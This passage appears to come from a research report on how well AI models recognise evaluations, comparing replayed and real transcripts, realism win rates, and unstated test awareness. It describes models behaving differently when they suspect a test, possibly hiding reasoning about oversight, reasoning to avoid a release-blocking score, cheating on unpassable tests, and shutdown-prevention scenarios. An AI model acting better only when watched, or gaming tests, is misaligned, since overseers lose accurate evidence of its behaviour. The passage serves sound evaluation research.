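This effect remained when the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages with new ones written by the judge, much as a replay does. The source model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in scores, and replacing more messages did not steadily reduce that share. The researchers recommend using transcripts from the judge's own family. A developer does this when it replays its previous model's sessions, but an outsider who tests a Claude model on Gemini's sessions would start from prefixes that look more like tests.

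The judges labelled real coding sessions as tests in about half of their answers, so the 5.38% figure for ChatGPT conversations doesn't apply to agents or to other questions. The choice of question affects the result even for the same transcripts. Using a fixed set of questions, rather than questions chosen for each model, understated some models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 AUROC.

### Why outside testers found that models could tell

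The outside testers of Claude Mythos Preview, who ran the sabotage continuation test, also measured whether models could recognise real use. They reproduced real deployment tasks in evaluation scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools during a test. They then asked models to identify the real deployment data. In a similar experiment, they reproduced the tasks with the system that generated transcripts for the continuation test. Anthropic reports these results, along with how often the models mentioned a possible test when nobody had asked:

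| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified real data, evaluation scaffolding | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Identified real data, continuation test's system | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Mentioned a possible test, ordinary research tasks | 12% | 0% | 16% |
| Mentioned a possible test, continuation test | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

On an equal mix of real and replayed conversations, OpenAI's detector would have correctly identified 94.62% of the real ones and 5.12% of the replays. Its average accuracy would have been 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. The outside testers' models reached 66–80% on a roughly comparable scale.

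Both results can be true because the two teams rebuilt different amounts of the session. OpenAI kept the real conversation and regenerated one response. The outside testers reproduced whole tasks in test software, so the instructions, the tool results and every model turn could contain clues. They also studied agents rather than a chat model.

OpenAI's detector also had to separate ordinary use from tests in general, and could label anything without an exam-like format as ordinary use, while the testers' models had to separate real data from close copies. Suppose a model gives real conversations a suspicion score of 10 out of 100 and replays a score of 20, but labels only scores above 50 as tests. It would label both as ordinary use, even though their scores make them easy to tell apart. Similar classification rates therefore don't prove that the replays were indistinguishable from live use.

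So starting from a real task is not enough to make a session look real. A replayed agent session probably falls between the two cases. If it branches late and the original files are restored, most of what the candidate reads is genuine. OpenAI's Codex replays support the more optimistic view, since a discriminator could do no better than guess which sessions were replays. However, OpenAI had tuned the simulator against that discriminator.

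### Comparing transcripts in pairs

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, describe a measure in which a judge model reads a test transcript alongside a real one and says which is the test. The judge compares the test transcript with each transcript in a set of real ones, and the *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly. A rate of 50% means the judge is guessing, and a rate near zero means it almost always spots the test. This measure doesn't depend on where a model draws the line between a test and real use.

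The measure addresses weaknesses in two earlier approaches. Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses unstated awareness. Asking the model to rate a transcript's realism afterwards can reveal that awareness, but the ratings are hard to interpret because nobody knows how well calibrated they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. Comparing transcripts in pairs helps because even a judge that would rate both as tests has to pick the one that looks more like a test.

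Kissane and colleagues applied the measure to tests made with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario and simulates the user and tools. In five scenarios, the model under test had to fix code that could never pass its tests, and it was told not to change those tests. With ordinary Petri, the realism win rate was 4.6%. When the auditor could also use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which a replay already has, the rate rose to 32.8%. The judge still identified the test in about two thirds of the pairs, close to the outside testers' results.

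Real resources helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent the shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real resources. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to only 19.3%.

Real conversations can make a model suspect a test for the same reason. When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick harmful WildChat conversations as the tests. In a simple replay, Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write new responses to the opening messages of such conversations. Both models mentioned a possible test in about 1% of their responses. That is more than a hundred times the rate in OpenAI's ordinary chat replays, though the models and graders were different.

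This matters for replays that begin just before serious misbehaviour, such as Anthropic's replays of its security incidents. They are likely to make a model more suspicious than a random sample of replays would, even if every word of the prefix is real. A fair comparison uses equally alarming live sessions, since a model may suspect a test there too. Comparing them with everyday coding sessions would make the replays look less realistic than they are.

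More realistic tests did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but with wide error bars. Awareness of being tested may not affect cheating in these models. Alternatively, as Kissane and colleagues note, a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test or in real use. Their tests never came close to making a model certain that it was in real use.

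Newer models are harder to fool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports realism win rates judged by another instance of the model under test. For ordinary Petri tests, the rate was 10% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6% when the auditor drafted several versions of each step and revised them using the target model's criticism.

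In the more realistic tests, concerning behaviour also became more common in the two Claude models and less common in GPT-5.5. But the revisions had changed the scenarios too. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was largely drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about blatant wrongdoing, and the revised tests no longer contained such blatant provocation. Replay has an advantage here because a tester can improve the tools or formatting while keeping the user's situation exactly the same.

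### Unstated awareness

A model can recognise a test without saying so. Opus 4.6 never mentioned a possible test in the outside testers' ordinary research tasks, but when asked, it identified real data 76% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 was worse at identifying real data but mentioned tests most often. Williams and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-5.2. In eight of the 15 tests for scheming, the monitor found no stated awareness of being tested, yet the detector classified more than 99% of the transcripts as tests.

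Stated awareness is also hard to count. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which cover the newest replayed agent sessions, count any mention of a possible test as awareness. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used simulated versions of AISI's security incident, separates raising the possibility from accepting it. Most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. But every model except Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and both kinds of statement often appeared in the same run.

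Whether a model mentions a test may depend on whether knowing about the test is useful to it. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the model was told that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would prevent its release. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over training, but this did not happen when the instructions said that a low score would prevent release. In most replayed conversations, the model has no use for knowing whether it is in a test, so its failure to mention one is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

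Unprompted remarks therefore give a lower limit on awareness, and how well a model recognises tests when asked is probably closer to an upper limit. The upper limit gives a rough estimate of how much misbehaviour a test might miss because of unstated awareness. If a model either finds a clear giveaway or guesses, as assumed earlier for OpenAI's discriminator, Mythos Preview's 78% implies a giveaway in 56% of sessions. If it behaved perfectly whenever it found a giveaway in a test, the test would show only 44% of its misbehaviour, and the true rate would be about 2.3 times the measured one. For Sonnet 4.6's 66%, the factor would be about 1.5. The factor could be much larger if giveaways are most common in the sessions where the model is tempted to misbehave.

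Asking a model about a replay can't show whether it had already noticed, because the question raises the possibility of a test. Good behaviour doesn't show whether it noticed either. In a test that pushed OpenAI's o3 to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs late in one stage of training to 0.7% in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says that o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

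Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look more directly for awareness of being tested. *EvalDetectBench* cites studies that detected this awareness inside an open-weight Llama model, and others that changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals for it. A developer could run the same replay with those signals suppressed. More misbehaviour would suggest that unstated awareness had been reducing it, although suppressing the signals might also make the model less cautious in general.

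Comparing a replay with later traffic would show whether a model behaves differently in live use, but a model that expects monitoring in both could behave well in both. OpenAI warns that such a model might misbehave where it concludes that its actions are less likely to be logged, for example in work with sensitive data-retention rules. A model might conclude this in Temporary Chats or ChatGPT Enterprise, and Williams and colleagues left both out of their replays and the real traffic they used to check them.
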